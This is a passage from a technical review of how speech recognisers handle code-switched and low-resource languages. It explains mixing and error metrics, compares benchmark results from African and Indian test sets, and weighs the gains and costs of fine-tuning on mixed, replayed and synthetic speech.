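The Code-Mixing Index (CMI) measures how evenly an utterance is divided between languages. If *n* is the number of words, *u* the number that belong to no particular language, and max(*w*ᵢ) the number in the most common language,

CMI = 100 × [1 − max(*w*ᵢ) / (*n* − *u*)].

If every word is language-independent, CMI is zero by definition. The airport sentence has seven words, five English and two Yoruba, so its CMI is 100 × (1 − 5/7), or 28.6. An utterance in one language scores 0, and an utterance in two languages scores at most 50, when its words are evenly split.

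CMI ignores word order. A second measure, the number of switch points, counts each word whose language differs from the previous word's. The airport sentence has three switch points, at "love", the second *mo* and "hate". If the two Yoruba words both came at the start, the sentence would have only one switch point but the same CMI.

Ashungafac and colleagues calculated both measures for AfriSwitch, their collection of 61.36 hours of code-switched speech in 16 African languages and varieties. Akan and Swahili show how far the two can differ. The last two columns follow from the hours, utterances and switches that they report:

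| Language | CMI | Switches per utterance | Average utterance | Switches per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akan | 28.2 | 2.9 | 13.4 seconds | 12.9 |
| Swahili | 25.7 | 10.3 | 21.5 seconds | 28.7 |
| Yoruba | 22.9 | 5.3 | 9.6 seconds | 33.3 |
| Wolof | 17.5 | 5.0 | 7.7 seconds | 38.7 |

Akan and Swahili speakers mixed their languages in similar proportions, but Swahili speakers switched between them more often. Ashungafac and colleagues conclude that the Swahili speakers inserted short stretches of English, while the Akan speakers used longer stretches of each language. They also describe Swahili as having by far the highest rate of switching, which is true only per utterance. The Swahili utterances are longer, and the Yoruba and Wolof speakers switched more per minute.

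The figures describe only the corpus, not how people usually talk, because annotators chose YouTube videos and podcasts for their code-switching. Software tagged the English words, and people checked a subset. Some differences between languages may therefore come from the selection or the tagging.

Neither measure reliably predicts recognition errors. Gupta and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model for each of 32 combinations of recogniser and language pair, and CMI significantly predicted whether an utterance contained an error in only 2 of them. Extra switches made errors more likely for six of seven recognisers on French mixed with English, but rarely on other pairs. In the English–Yoruba study, the average WER of the stronger systems rose from 66.9% on recordings with the least frequent switching to 71.2% on those with the most frequent. The languages being mixed, and how well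 the recogniser handles each one, probably matter more than the amount of mixing.

### Five systems on African conversation

Ashungafac and colleagues tested five systems on 12 of the 16 AfriSwitch languages without fine-tuning them. They told each system the main language of every utterance, which made the task easier than in a service that has to detect the language. These are the WERs for six languages, with the average for all 12:

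| Language | Sahara V2.5 | Omnilingual | Gemini 3.6 | ElevenLabs | Sahara V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 24.6% | 52.0% | 45.1% | 51.8% | 50.4% |
| Afrikaans | 26.5% | 30.4% | 36.9% | 26.0% | 59.1% |
| Swahili | 34.1% | 39.2% | 36.4% | 39.0% | 43.3% |
| Akan | 36.7% | 37.4% | 52.8% | 78.8% | 34.5% |
| Luganda | 43.9% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 90.7% | 90.0% |
| Zulu | 49.3% | 48.2% | 50.8% | 62.0% | 81.0% |
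| Average of 12 languages | 35.93% | 51.46% | 55.05% | 56.48% | 59.90% |

Sahara V2.5 had the lowest average WER, and no system had a WER below 24% on any language. Omnilingual supports 1,600 languages but did worse than Sahara V2.5 on 11 of the 12 tested, and did better only on Zulu, by about one point. Official support for a language is therefore weak evidence that a model can transcribe conversation in it.

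The researchers work for Intron, which makes and sells both versions of Sahara. ITWeb Africa's *Intron launches African speech model* identifies Tobi Olatunji, one of the three, as the company's founder and chief executive. Intron also wrote the spelling rules for scoring each language and has not released them. The recordings are public, so other researchers can repeat the tests, but they cannot reproduce the scoring exactly. The rules might also favour Sahara's spellings. The paper says Sahara V2.5 was best on ten languages, but its results show nine. ElevenLabs did better on Afrikaans, Omnilingual on Zulu, and Sahara V2 on Akan.

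Spelling rules alone cannot easily explain Sahara V2.5's lead of more than 15 points over its nearest competitor. Ashungafac and colleagues attribute the lead to training aimed at African languages, but Sahara V2 also targeted those languages and had the worst average of the five systems. TechCabal's *Nigerian AI startup Intron expands speech recognition platform to 57 languages* (2026) reports that V2 came with a bilingual Swahili–English recogniser. V2 still had the highest WER on Swahili in the AfriSwitch test, though the test may not have used the bilingual version. The addition of code-switched training data may explain V2.5's improvement. ITWeb Africa reports that V2.5 handles 12 language pairs.

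AfriSwitch also can't show how much of the error comes from switching. Ashungafac and colleagues compare their results with published error rates on monolingual test sets, but those sets differ from AfriSwitch in more than language mixing. AfriSwitch uses conversations from YouTube and podcasts, and its scoring counts a missing tone mark as an error, which many earlier tests do not.

Gupta and colleagues isolate the effect better by comparing requests that mix two languages with single-language versions of the same requests. They wrote 1,212 mixed workplace requests and had synthetic voices read them. For the three strongest systems, mixing raised the WER by about two to five points. For two weaker systems, the rise reached seven to ten points on the harder language pairs. In one French–English request, all the systems transcribed computer names such as "host-2854" correctly when the request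 was entirely in English or entirely in French, but all garbled them in the mixed version.

These languages are well resourced, and the speech had no background noise or hesitation, so switching probably causes more errors in real conversation. ElevenLabs also made the synthetic voices, which may have favoured its own recogniser. That recogniser's WER was between 2% and 7% on the mixed requests and averaged 56% on AfriSwitch. Most of the AfriSwitch errors therefore probably come from poor coverage of African languages and natural conversation, with switching adding to them.

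### English and Yoruba in the same sentence

Okocha and Grant scored English and Yoruba words separately. They tested 11 systems on 2,000 recordings from a corpus of 100 speakers. The recordings averaged about eight or nine words and two or three language switches each. Six systems were speech recognisers, and five were audio language models, which attach a speech component to a large language model and take written instructions.

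Three of the audio language models had WERs above 100%. They translated, repeated themselves or, in one case, copied their instructions into nearly a third of the transcripts. A plainer instruction cut that copying to 0.2% in a follow-up test on 1,000 recordings, so these scores depend heavily on the prompt. The other eight systems transcribed faithfully, in the sense that their errors were mostly wrong words in place of right ones. These are the results for four of them, with Whisper shown under both language settings:

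| System | WER | English words | Yoruba words | First word after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet | 66.1% | 34.4% | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Kimi-Audio | 66.2% | 32.9% | 97.5% | 66.8% |
| Canary-Qwen | 70.0% | 33.5% | 99.4% | 68.7% |
| Whisper, set to English | 71.2% | 36.8% | 98.9% | 70.2% |
| Whisper, detecting the language | 74.8% | 46.0% | 96.6% | 73.0% |

Across the eight systems Okocha and Grant tested, counting the two Whisper settings separately, the error rate was 33% to 46% on English words and above 96% on Yoruba words. Most of the Yoruba errors were in the words themselves rather than their tone marks, since ignoring all the marks on Yoruba letters lowered WER by only 0.1 points for Parakeet and 1.9 points for Kimi-Audio.

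Several of the systems were unlikely to do well, because Parakeet and Canary-Qwen are English recognisers and one of the Whisper settings specified English. The results are good evidence that these widely available systems cannot transcribe Yoruba in mixed speech, but weaker evidence that code-switching is the cause, because the study did not test the systems on Yoruba alone.

### Scoring the words at the switch

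A WER of 66% is plainly bad, but it does not reveal that one language is failing almost completely. If *p* is the share of words in the embedded language, and insertions are few,

WER ≈ (1 − *p*) × *E*ₘ + *p* × *E*ₑ,

where *E*ₘ and *E*ₑ are the error rates on matrix and embedded words. Suppose one word in ten is English in otherwise Swahili speech. A recogniser that gets 10% of the Swahili words and all the English words wrong has a WER of 19%. So does one that gets 17% of the Swahili and 37% of the English wrong. The WER gives a team no reason to prefer the second, even though the first drops every English word.

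The English–Yoruba recordings contain roughly equal amounts of each language, so the failure on Yoruba has a large effect on the overall result. Failure on the embedded language is easiest to miss when that language supplies only a few words, as in the plastering example.

Ugan and colleagues addressed this with the Point-of-Interest Error Rate (PIER), the measure behind the English-word figures for Egyptian Arabic above. A person or a program first tags the words that matter, usually those in the embedded language. The scoring program aligns the output with the whole reference as usual, but counts errors only at the tagged positions:

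PIER = errors at tagged words / number of tagged words.

For the Omnilingual transcript of the plastering example, PIER is 8/8, or 100%, against a WER of 38%.

WER and PIER can move in opposite directions. Ugan and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on single-language Spanish and English recordings, then tested it on conversations that mixed the two. WER fell from 29.4% to 27.9%, while PIER on the English words rose from 36.4% to 50.8%. A team tracking only WER would have concluded that the model had improved on this speech. The result also suggests that fine-tuning on a corpus without mixed speech can make a recogniser worse at it, even if the corpus includes both languages.

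PIER can also measure errors on different kinds of mixing separately. On the Egyptian Arabic recordings, Whisper's PIER was 49.5% on whole English words and 105.7% on words that combine parts of Arabic and English, as *amedownload* combines Swahili and English. Like WER, PIER can exceed 100% because it counts insertions.

Other measures count errors only on words near a language switch. *Gujarati-English Code-Switching Speech Recognition using ensemble prediction of spoken language* (2024) describes one that covers only words next to a word of the other language. Okocha and Grant use the switch-entry token error rate (SETER), which covers only the first word after each switch, as in the last column of their results above. They also use SPER@*k*, a switch-point error rate that covers every word within *k* words of that position. In the airport sentence, Parakeet got all three switch-entry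 words wrong, so its SETER is 100%, while its WER is 6/7, or 86%.

Over the 2,000 recordings, Parakeet and Kimi-Audio tied on WER, but Kimi-Audio's SETER was 2.1 points lower. Okocha and Grant resampled the recordings a thousand times and found that this difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. It is still small compared with the error rate, as both systems got about two-thirds of the switch-entry words wrong.

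The direction of the switch made a much larger difference. The stronger systems got 95% to 100% of the first words wrong after a switch into Yoruba, and 40% to 53% after a switch into English. Okocha and Grant suggest that the models return readily to English but tend not to switch into Yoruba. A simpler explanation is that the models may not be able to recognise Yoruba anywhere, since their error rate on all Yoruba words was near 99%.

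A team should therefore check the error rate in each language before interpreting errors where the speaker switches. Once a recogniser handles both languages well on their own, SETER can show whether switching between them causes additional errors. All these measures need reference transcripts that mark the language of each word. AfriSwitch tags the English words, so PIER can be calculated for its recordings, but Ashungafac and colleagues have published only WERs so far.

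## What code-switched training data gains and costs

The obvious remedy for a recogniser that fails on mixed speech is to train it on mixed speech, but it may then get worse at each language on its own. This happened when researchers fine-tuned models on mixed recordings alone, but mostly did not when they kept single-language recordings in the training data.

Most of the evidence comes from a few language pairs. *Code-Switching in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (Agro, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) reviews 127 papers published from 2018 to 2024. About 76% deal with Mandarin, Hindi or Arabic mixed with English, and more than half deal with Mandarin and English. Agro and colleagues also note that positive findings often lack replication on newer datasets, so a team working on Wolof and French should treat these effect sizes as rough guides.

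### How fine-tuning makes a model forget

Fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model also uses for every other language it has learned. If a change helps with Swahili–English speech but makes French worse, the training process doesn't detect the damage, because the training recordings contain no French. The damage can add up over thousands of steps. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, although the forgetting is often only partial.

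Fine-tuning on a small amount of speech in a new language can make a model worse at languages it already recognized. Xiao, Mahmudi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition*, fine-tuned the small version of Whisper on less than three hours of Lelepa, a language of Vanuatu. The model's WER rose from 15.7% to 26.2% on English and from 24.3% to 40.3% on French. Zolkepli (2026), in *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, fine-tuned multilingual models on 82 hours of speech in 50 low-resource languages and tested 20 of the models on English, Spanish, French and German. CER rose in all 20, by a median of 5.7 points and a maximum of 46.4.

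One common precaution against forgetting is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, called low-rank adapters. In Zolkepli's experiments, adapters reduced forgetting in two of three models but increased it slightly in Whisper large-v3. They give little protection to languages learned through the adapters themselves. Xiao and colleagues trained Whisper on two languages of Vanuatu, first Nafsan and then Lelepa. With adapters, the WER on Nafsan rose from 53.2% to 84.4%. When they trained all the weights instead, it stayed near 46%, but the model barely learned Lelepa.

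Code-switched speech contains both languages, but rarely in equal proportions. Mandarin sentences with a few English words in them give a model little training on whole English sentences.

### Mixed recordings alone, or with each language

Word error rate suits English but not Mandarin, which has no spaces between words. Studies of mixed speech therefore often use the mixed error rate (MER), which counts errors in words for one language and in characters for the other. For Nepali and English,

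MER = (English word errors + Nepali character errors) / (English words + Nepali characters).

If a reference contains four English words and 30 Nepali characters, and the recogniser gets one word and two characters wrong, MER is 3/34, or 8.8%. A Nepali word of five characters therefore counts five times as much as an English word.

*Code-switching Speech Recognition Under the Lens* compares several ways of training on Mandarin and English. The mixed recordings are 193 hours of speech from mainland China, in which most sentences are Mandarin with one or two English words. The researchers fine-tuned Whisper small on these alone. They also trained a Conformer, a type of neural network, from scratch in two ways. One version learned from about 900 hours of separate Mandarin and English and then from the mixed speech, and the other learned from everything together:

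| Model and training | Mandarin alone (CER) | English alone (WER) | Mixed speech (MER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small, as released | 19.0% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| Whisper small, fine-tuned on mixed speech | 15.8% | 13.3% | 8.8% |
| Conformer, separate languages only | 3.7% | 4.5% | 33.9% |
| The same Conformer, then fine-tuned on mixed speech | 19.9% | 87.0% | 11.2% |
| Conformer, everything together | 4.8% | 5.7% | 8.8% |

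Fine-tuning on code-switched speech nearly quadrupled Whisper's error on English but lowered it on Mandarin, probably because the code-switched data is mostly Mandarin and comes from the same project as the Mandarin test recordings. The English test consists of audiobooks, which are unlike anything in the fine-tuning data.

The Conformer's results depended heavily on the order of training. When it learned the mixed speech last, in a second step, it almost lost its ability to recognize English. Training on everything together raised the error on each language by about one point compared with training on the separate languages alone, but gave a lower error on mixed speech than the two-step method. That is a good trade-off for a service whose users switch languages.

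The researchers did not repeat this joint training with Whisper. When they added Mandarin recordings to its mixed fine-tuning data, MER on mixed speech rose slightly, from 8.8% to 8.9% with 100 extra hours and to 9.2% with 500. They did not report the effect on Mandarin or English alone.

### A small dose of mixed speech

Brief fine-tuning can cause only slight forgetting. In *Synthetic-to-Real Code-Switched ASR*, Paudel (2026) took a multilingual model for Indian languages and Nepali and adapted it to conversations that mix Nepali and English. The training set was under an hour of synthetic voices reading 211 mixed sentences written by a language model. Paudel froze the part of the network that processes sound and trained only the part that writes the text. A second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several transcripts of each recording and is rewarded for the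 more accurate ones.

The main test was 11.9 hours of Nepali podcasts with 52 speakers. Paudel also tested each language separately, on 1,000 recordings. All the figures are MERs, and the column for switches covers only the words next to a change of language:

| Stage | Podcasts | At switches | Nepali alone | English alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.40% | 35.89% | 20.80% | 4.21% |
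| After fine-tuning | 21.52% | 28.77% | 18.09% | 5.38% |
| After reinforcement learning | 21.49% | 28.70% | 18.42% | 5.27% |

Nepali improved by 2.4 points overall and English got worse by 1.1. The second stage changed only 173 of the 10,214 podcast transcripts, so nearly all of the gain and the loss came from fine-tuning.

The English loss is smaller than it looks in MER, since English WER barely changed (3.33% before adaptation and 3.38% after). The two measures differ because the adapted model sometimes wrote English words in Nepali script. If it writes "they" as two Nepali characters, WER counts one error, while MER counts a missing English word and two inserted characters. A reader who knows both scripts could still follow the transcript, but a program searching it for English words would miss those written in Nepali script.

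Some of the improvement at switches may also come from learning the transcripts' spelling conventions. In the examples Paudel prints, the original model put a hyphen before Nepali endings attached to English words, while the reference transcripts leave it out. Unless the scoring program ignored hyphens, learning to drop them would lower the error at switches.

Freezing the sound-processing part of the model probably helped protect English. In the Lelepa experiments, adapters on the text-writing part alone left the English WER at 18.3%, against 31.3% for adapters on the sound-processing part alone. But the protected model learned Lelepa less well, with a CER of 34.7% against 27.3% when all the weights were trained. Nepali was easier to adapt to because the model already covered it.

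### Replaying old recordings

A team that needs longer fine-tuning can use replay, which mixes a sample of the old training data into the new. Changes that harm the old skills then increase the training error, so training tends to preserve those skills.

Farooq and Saz (2025), in *SAGE*, measured how much replay saves. They began with a model fine-tuned on 1,217 hours of separate Arabic and English speech. They then fine-tuned it further on artificial mixed speech, with and without 100 replayed hours of each language. These are the average WERs on three Arabic collections and on two collections of real Arabic–English conversation:

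| Further training | Arabic | Arabic–English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 48.8% |
| 250 hours mixed | 26.9% | 41.0% |
| 250 hours mixed, 200 hours replayed | 22.9% | 42.1% |
| 100 hours mixed, 200 hours replayed | 22.8% | 42.4% |

Training on the mixed speech alone raised the error on Arabic by 5.3 points. Replaying about a sixth of the original data removed about three quarters of that increase, but it also reduced the gain on Arabic–English speech from 7.8 points to 6.7.

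The averages understate how much replay reduces the improvement on sentences that switch languages, because the Arabic–English collections also contain sentences in one language. On the switched sentences of one test set, WER fell from 61.7% to 46.1% with mixed speech alone and to 50.5% with replay. A team can adjust the proportions of mixed speech and replay to suit its users. A service for people who switch constantly needs less replay than one whose callers mostly speak Arabic.

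Replay requires the old data, and OpenAI has not released the recordings behind Whisper. A team can instead replay public recordings, where they exist, of the languages it wants to protect. Another method, which Agro and colleagues describe, needs no old recordings. It adds a penalty during training when the model's outputs depart from the original model's. In the 2020 study that proposed it, this method did consistently better than plain fine-tuning on both single-language and mixed-language tests.

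### Training on each language separately

Good data in each language separately may not make up for a shortage of mixed recordings, and sometimes it makes recognition of mixed speech worse. In the Spanish–English experiment by Ugan and colleagues, training on such data lowered Whisper's overall WER but raised the error on the English words. The training data covered both languages, but no recording switched between them, so the model probably learned to stay in the language it started with.

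Zolkepli's fifty-language study found a similar pattern in many more models, although its training data contained no English. The test used sentences in five of the languages with English words and phrases mixed in. Fine-tuning lowered the CER on these clips in 17 of the 20 models that could be compared, by a median of 22.7 points. But in Gujarati, Burmese and Tajik, which do not use the Latin alphabet, the share of English words that the median model wrote in English fell from 12% to 1%. For example, a fine-tuned model that was told the clip was in Gujarati wrote the English words in Gujarati script or left them out.

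The fine-tuned models still performed much worse on mixed speech than on the same languages alone, with a median CER of 36.2% against 15.0%. Mixing may not account for the whole gap, because the mixed clips have synthetic voices with a join at each switch, while the single-language clips are recordings of people reading.

Nguyen and Tran (2025), in *Can we train ASR systems on Code-switch without real code-switch data?*, ran the comparison that separates the two kinds of data. They fine-tuned models on 3,775 hours of single-language speech in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, the languages of Singapore. They then trained again with 3,000 hours of artificial mixed speech added, which they made from the same recordings. The table gives the average error across the four languages and the error on three kinds of mixed speech, for Whisper and for Meta's SeamlessM4T. The figures are WERs, with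 characters as the unit for Mandarin:

| Model and training data | Each language alone | Malay–English | Mandarin–Malay | Tamil–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, as released | 35.3% | 30.7% | 58.7% | 114.6% |
| Whisper, single-language speech | 24.2% | 30.5% | 76.1% | 188.9% |
| Whisper, with mixed speech added | 20.5% | 16.8% | 58.2% | 51.4% |
| SeamlessM4T, as released | 29.3% | 38.4% | 57.1% | 63.4% |
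| SeamlessM4T, single-language speech | 14.9% | 13.1% | 71.1% | 58.8% |
| SeamlessM4T, with mixed speech added | 14.7% | 14.6% | 39.7% | 38.6% |

Single-language training made both models much worse on Mandarin–Malay speech while making them better at each language on average. For SeamlessM4T on Malay–English, single-language training was enough, and adding code-switched speech raised the error by 1.5 points. No simple rule about the languages explains the difference, so a team has to test its own language pair.

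Adding code-switched speech did not make either model worse on single-language speech. Whisper's error on English rose from 22.0% to 29.0% after training, but nearly all of the rise had already occurred with single-language data. The average improved mainly because the error on Tamil fell from 37.6% to 23.4%. These results agree with those from the jointly trained Conformer, and they come from the kind of pretrained models most teams now use.

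### Artificial mixed speech as a substitute

Collecting mixed speech is expensive because the transcribers have to know both languages, so several of these studies created it artificially. Farooq and Saz used splicing, in which a program cuts a fragment of two to four words from a recording in one language and inserts it between words, or at either end, of a recording in the other. The program then evens out the volume and smooths the joins. In their printed example, "the students" is inserted into an unrelated Arabic sentence. Splicing needs only single-language recordings and a way to find where each word begins and ends.

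Nguyen and Tran spliced more carefully. They translated each sentence, matched the words of the two versions, and replaced 10–30% of the sentence with the corresponding phrases from the other language. The resulting sentences make sense and keep the word order of the first language. The Malay–English sentences had a Code-Mixing Index of 38.4, close to the 36.9 of the test recordings.

The gains on those test recordings may still overstate how much the models improve on spontaneous mixed conversation, which none of the three tests contains. For the Malay–English and Mandarin–Malay tests, Singaporeans read aloud conversations that ChatGPT had written. The Tamil–English test was built by joining whole sentences from existing collections.

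The other approach uses synthetic voices. *Code-switching Speech Recognition Under the Lens* separates the effect of the voices from that of the text. The researchers fine-tuned Whisper small on different versions of the Mandarin–English data and tested each model on real recordings:

| Fine-tuning data | Hours | MER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.9% |
| Real recordings | 193 | 8.8% |
| Synthetic voices reading the real transcripts | 180 | 10.5% |
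| Synthetic voices reading text by DeepSeek-R1 | 509 | 13.8% |
| Synthetic voices reading text by Qwen | 352 | 18.4% |

Replacing the real voices with artificial ones raised MER by 1.7 points. Replacing the real sentences with ones written by a language model raised it by at least another 3.3 points, even with about two to three times as many hours of speech. Artificial speech was more useful as a supplement to the real recordings. Adding 247 hours of it lowered MER from 8.8% to 8.3%, though with the large version of Whisper it raised MER from 6.6% to 6.8%.

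A second experiment also suggests that the text matters more than the accent. It used SEAME, a collection of spontaneous conversations from Singapore and Malaysia in which speakers often switch languages. On one of the SEAME test sets, a model trained on synthetic speech with SEAME's sentences and voices had an MER of 15.3%. Using American audiobook voices for the same sentences raised it to 17.4%. Keeping the SEAME voices but using the simpler sentences from mainland China raised it to 35.1%. A team with little mixed audio but some genuine mixed text, such as transcripts of conversations, could probably make better training data than a team that has to invent its sentences.

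These results overstate how well synthetic voices would work for low-resource languages. The researchers first tuned the voice generator on real mixed recordings, and without that step the SEAME figure was 26.3% instead of 15.3%. The generator had also learned Mandarin and English from large amounts of data. Many African languages have no voice generator of that quality.

Artificial speech also leaves out some features of bilingual speech. A splicing program that inserts whole words cannot produce *amedownload*, an English verb with Swahili prefixes. The inserted English comes from a different speaker, who usually has a different accent. Spontaneous speech also has hesitations and interjections such as the Singaporean *lah*, which still caused errors in every model that the Mandarin–English researchers examined.

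Real recordings can still improve a model already trained on many hours of artificial speech. Farooq and Saz fine-tuned their model, trained on 250 hours of spliced speech, on one hour from each of the two collections of Arabic–English conversation. With a language model attached, average WER fell from 36.0% to 31.1%. Fine-tuning on an hour from only one collection lowered it to 34.2% or 35.2%, depending on the collection. The real recordings came from the same collections as the test recordings, so part of the gain may come from familiar microphones and topics. Using all the available training recordings gave 32.3%, slightly worse than using two hours, and the paper does not explain why.

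Zolkepli trained Whisper large-v3 on a larger set of real recordings, 60 hours of Malaysian call-centre speech in which 26% of the words are English, and tested it on a public benchmark of many kinds of Malay and English speech. When told that the speech was Malay, the original model had a CER of 14.9%, largely because it translated English into Malay. It did this on 57 of the 91 clips that were mostly English. After training, it translated none of these clips, and CER fell to 6.0%. But letting the original model detect the language cut the number of translated clips to nine and the CER to 8.9% without any new recordings.

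Across the models in that test, recognition improved about as much on clips with two or more English words as on clips with fewer. Zolkepli concludes that the models mainly learned this kind of speech from the calls, and that the calls did little for switching in particular. Nobody trained the same models on Malay calls without English, so it is unknown how much the mixing itself helped them.

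## How test sets and averages hide the cost of narrow data

A test set drawn from a team's own recordings has the same dialect and style as the training data, so it measures accuracy only on people like the training speakers, even when the two sets have no speakers in common.

Suppose group *i* supplies a share *p*ᵢ of the words in the test, and the recogniser has a WER of *E*ᵢ on that group. The test score is a weighted average:

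WER on the test = Σ *p*ᵢ*E*ᵢ.

The people who use the system have their own shares, *q*ᵢ, so the error rate they get is

WER in use = Σ *q*ᵢ*E*ᵢ.

If the test leaves out a group, *p*ᵢ is zero, and that group's error rate has no effect on the score. In the invented language, with WERs of 20% in the capital, 30% in the east and 60% in the north, a team that tested only speakers from the capital would measure 20%. If 40% of the words came from callers in the capital, 30% from the east and 30% from the north, the WER in use would be 35%.

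A test set that covers every group does not help much when one group dominates the average. With shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, the average WER for this language is 26%. A change to the model that lowered the capital's WER from 20% to 17% but raised the north's from 60% to 80% would bring the average down to 25.9%, and the team would probably adopt it. An unbalanced validation set can cause the same problem during training.

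In the smallest collections, the test set cannot contain a new voice. For *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (Lau, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers checked three public multilingual collections and found that the Zulu, Northern Sotho and Haitian Creole recordings in version 17 of Common Voice came from one speaker per language. A test set drawn from any of these languages measures only how well the system recognises one person's speech.

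### FLEURS and read test speech

FLEURS is a common test for low-resource languages because it covers about a hundred languages with the same sentences. Professional translators translated sentences from English Wikipedia into the other languages, and three native speakers read each one aloud. Lau and colleagues asked native speakers of around 40 languages to review samples from FLEURS and two other collections. The reviewers found that the FLEURS sentences were mostly formal, literary and encyclopedic, unlike everyday conversation.

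Conversation is much harder to transcribe than read speech. In *Vimarsha*, Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems on 22 Indian languages. Part of their test came from 5,099 people recorded in 356 districts, who read sentences aloud, answered prompts in their own words and talked in pairs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a WER of about 22% on the read speech and nearly 39% on the conversations. The conversations came over a telephone line, which cuts out the higher frequencies and may account for some of the difference.

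The other part of the test came from internet videos, and every system did worse on it. Amazon's recogniser was near the top on the field recordings, with a WER of 12.2%, but its WER on the videos was 36.8%. These clips overstate the error on typical videos, because the researchers kept only the ones that three recognisers transcribed differently or that contained noise and other background sounds.

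Read speech also leaves out much of what people say. *Sometin Beta Pass Notin* (Ogun, 2026) notes that Nigerians usually give dates and measurements in English even when speaking another language. To imitate conversation, Ogun slowed down read test recordings and sped them up to as much as twice the normal speed. This tests how well the recogniser transcribes fast speech, but the words still come from a prompt.

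FLEURS also does not state which dialects it covers. Lau and colleagues found that its Fula recordings contain only the variety spoken in Senegal, although more people speak the Guinean one, and that its Cape Verdean Creole comes entirely from the southern islands. The subset labelled Egyptian Arabic is almost entirely Modern Standard Arabic, with no sentence fully in dialect. In the Cantonese subset, about 90% of the sentences are in Standard Written Chinese, which is based on Mandarin, and the rest have no features specific to either that standard or written Cantonese. A recogniser that transcribed spoken Cantonese as Standard Written Chinese could have a low error rate on FLEURS, even though its users would expect to see the Cantonese words they said.

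### Voice of India

*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to test recognisers on the speech of a whole country. People across India recorded unscripted telephone conversations with each other on assigned everyday topics. The researchers paid the speakers and recruited them through Josh Talks, a digital platform with millions of users. They grouped the country's districts into 139 regional clusters of similar dialect and sampled each cluster in proportion to its population. The dataset contains 306,230 utterances in 15 languages, totalling 536 hours of speech from 36,691 speakers.

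They tested 14 systems, each on the languages it supports. Their scoring accepts several spellings of a word, so variant spellings explain little of the differences. These are the error rates of five systems on six of the languages:

| System | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Chhattisgarhi | Bhojpuri | Maithili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Audio | 5.0% | 6.1% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 20.9% | 24.8% |
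| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0% | 8.5% | 15.7% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 25.6% |
| IndicConformer | 8.2% | 10.7% | 19.9% | 31.6% | 35.4% | 24.7% |
| Omnilingual (larger version) | 13.7% | 22.8% | 43.1% | 26.3% | 31.4% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 33.9% | 44.9% | 64.2% | 45.2% | 49.0% | 60.4% |

Sarvam Audio, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, had the lowest error overall, but its error on Bhojpuri and Maithili was four to five times its error on Hindi. The researchers associate error below 20% with practical use, and no system achieved that on every language.

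The national census counts Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi as forms of Hindi. If a test grouped them the same way, Sarvam Audio's error on the three together, weighted by hours of speech, would be about 12%. That is more than twice its error for speakers of standard Hindi and well below its error for the other two groups.

Error rates varied even more by place. Averaged over four systems that cover all 15 languages, they ranged from about 4% in Nainital, in the Himalayan foothills, to 44% in Mannarakkat, in Kerala. They were below 10% across most of the Hindi-speaking north and tended to be lower in big cities. They were high in Kerala, in inland Karnataka, and in northern Bihar, where many people speak Maithili or Bhojpuri.

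These differences combine the effects of region and language. People in Nainital and Mannarakkat speak different languages, and Malayalam, the main language of Kerala, has long words that offer more chances for error. *Vimarsha* gives a better comparison because it shows a large gap within one language. For Kannada, IndicConformer's WER was 18.2% in the southern district of Hassan, but 47.6%, 52.2% and 54.9% in three northern districts of Karnataka. The researchers suggest that contact with Urdu and Marathi has shaped northern speech. Each district had only about nine speakers and six minutes of Kannada on average, so a single district's figure is uncertain, but chance is less likely to explain the high error in all three northern districts.

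Some of the highest error rates in *Voice of India* were for people who had moved. Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu, in the far south, had WERs of 55% to 65% even with the leading systems. Bhogale and colleagues do not explain why or say how many speakers were in this group. The full Chhattisgarhi sample has 349 speakers in 67 districts, about five per district, so the group may be only a handful of people. If the result holds, a service for migrant workers cannot rely on the error rate measured in their home state.

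Differences by gender, age and income were small by comparison. Women's speech had a WER 3.1 to 4.3 points lower than men's, and speakers aged 18 to 22 had higher error rates than those over 46. People with higher incomes had slightly higher error rates than others, and the researchers think this may be because they mix languages more. But a gap of three or four points between men and women is not negligible for a recogniser with an overall WER of 15%, and the researchers list it among the main weaknesses of the leading systems.

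The recruitment may have made the income gap look smaller than it is. Everyone in the sample had a phone, an internet connection and some familiarity with the platform. The researchers also removed recordings with poor sound. Among the recordings they kept, ElevenLabs' WER rose from 15.3% on the clearest quarter to 25.2% on the least clear, so if poorer speakers tend to have worse phones, the filter probably removed some of the errors on their speech. *Vimarsha*, which recruited people in the field across levels of education, found that Gemini's WER was over five points higher for people with no schooling than for graduates, while the other systems it compared by education showed little difference.

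The reference transcripts may also have favoured one system. IndicConformer, an open model from the research group AI4Bharat, drafted the references for Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili, and people then corrected them over several rounds. It ranked first or second in those four languages and between fourth and eighth in the other 11. Some of its choices may have survived the corrections, but its ranking is also higher because fewer rival systems cover those four languages.

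Bhogale and colleagues compared six systems on *Voice of India* and FLEURS. Systems with low error on FLEURS often did much worse on the telephone conversations in *Voice of India*, especially in languages that build long words out of many parts. The researchers think developers have tuned their systems to FLEURS, which is public, and they keep most of their own test private to prevent this. But FLEURS is also read speech, so the comparison can't separate the effect of tuning from that of speaking style.

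### When only one spelling counts as correct

Narrow test sets tend to make a recogniser look better than it is. Scoring against a single spelling makes it look worse, because legitimate variants count as errors. Norwegian, for example, has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. Lau and colleagues give an eight-word sentence in which four words differ between the two standards, including the word for "I" (*jeg* in Bokmål, *eg* in Nynorsk). A recogniser that identified every word correctly but wrote the sentence in a different standard from the reference transcript would have a WER of 50%.

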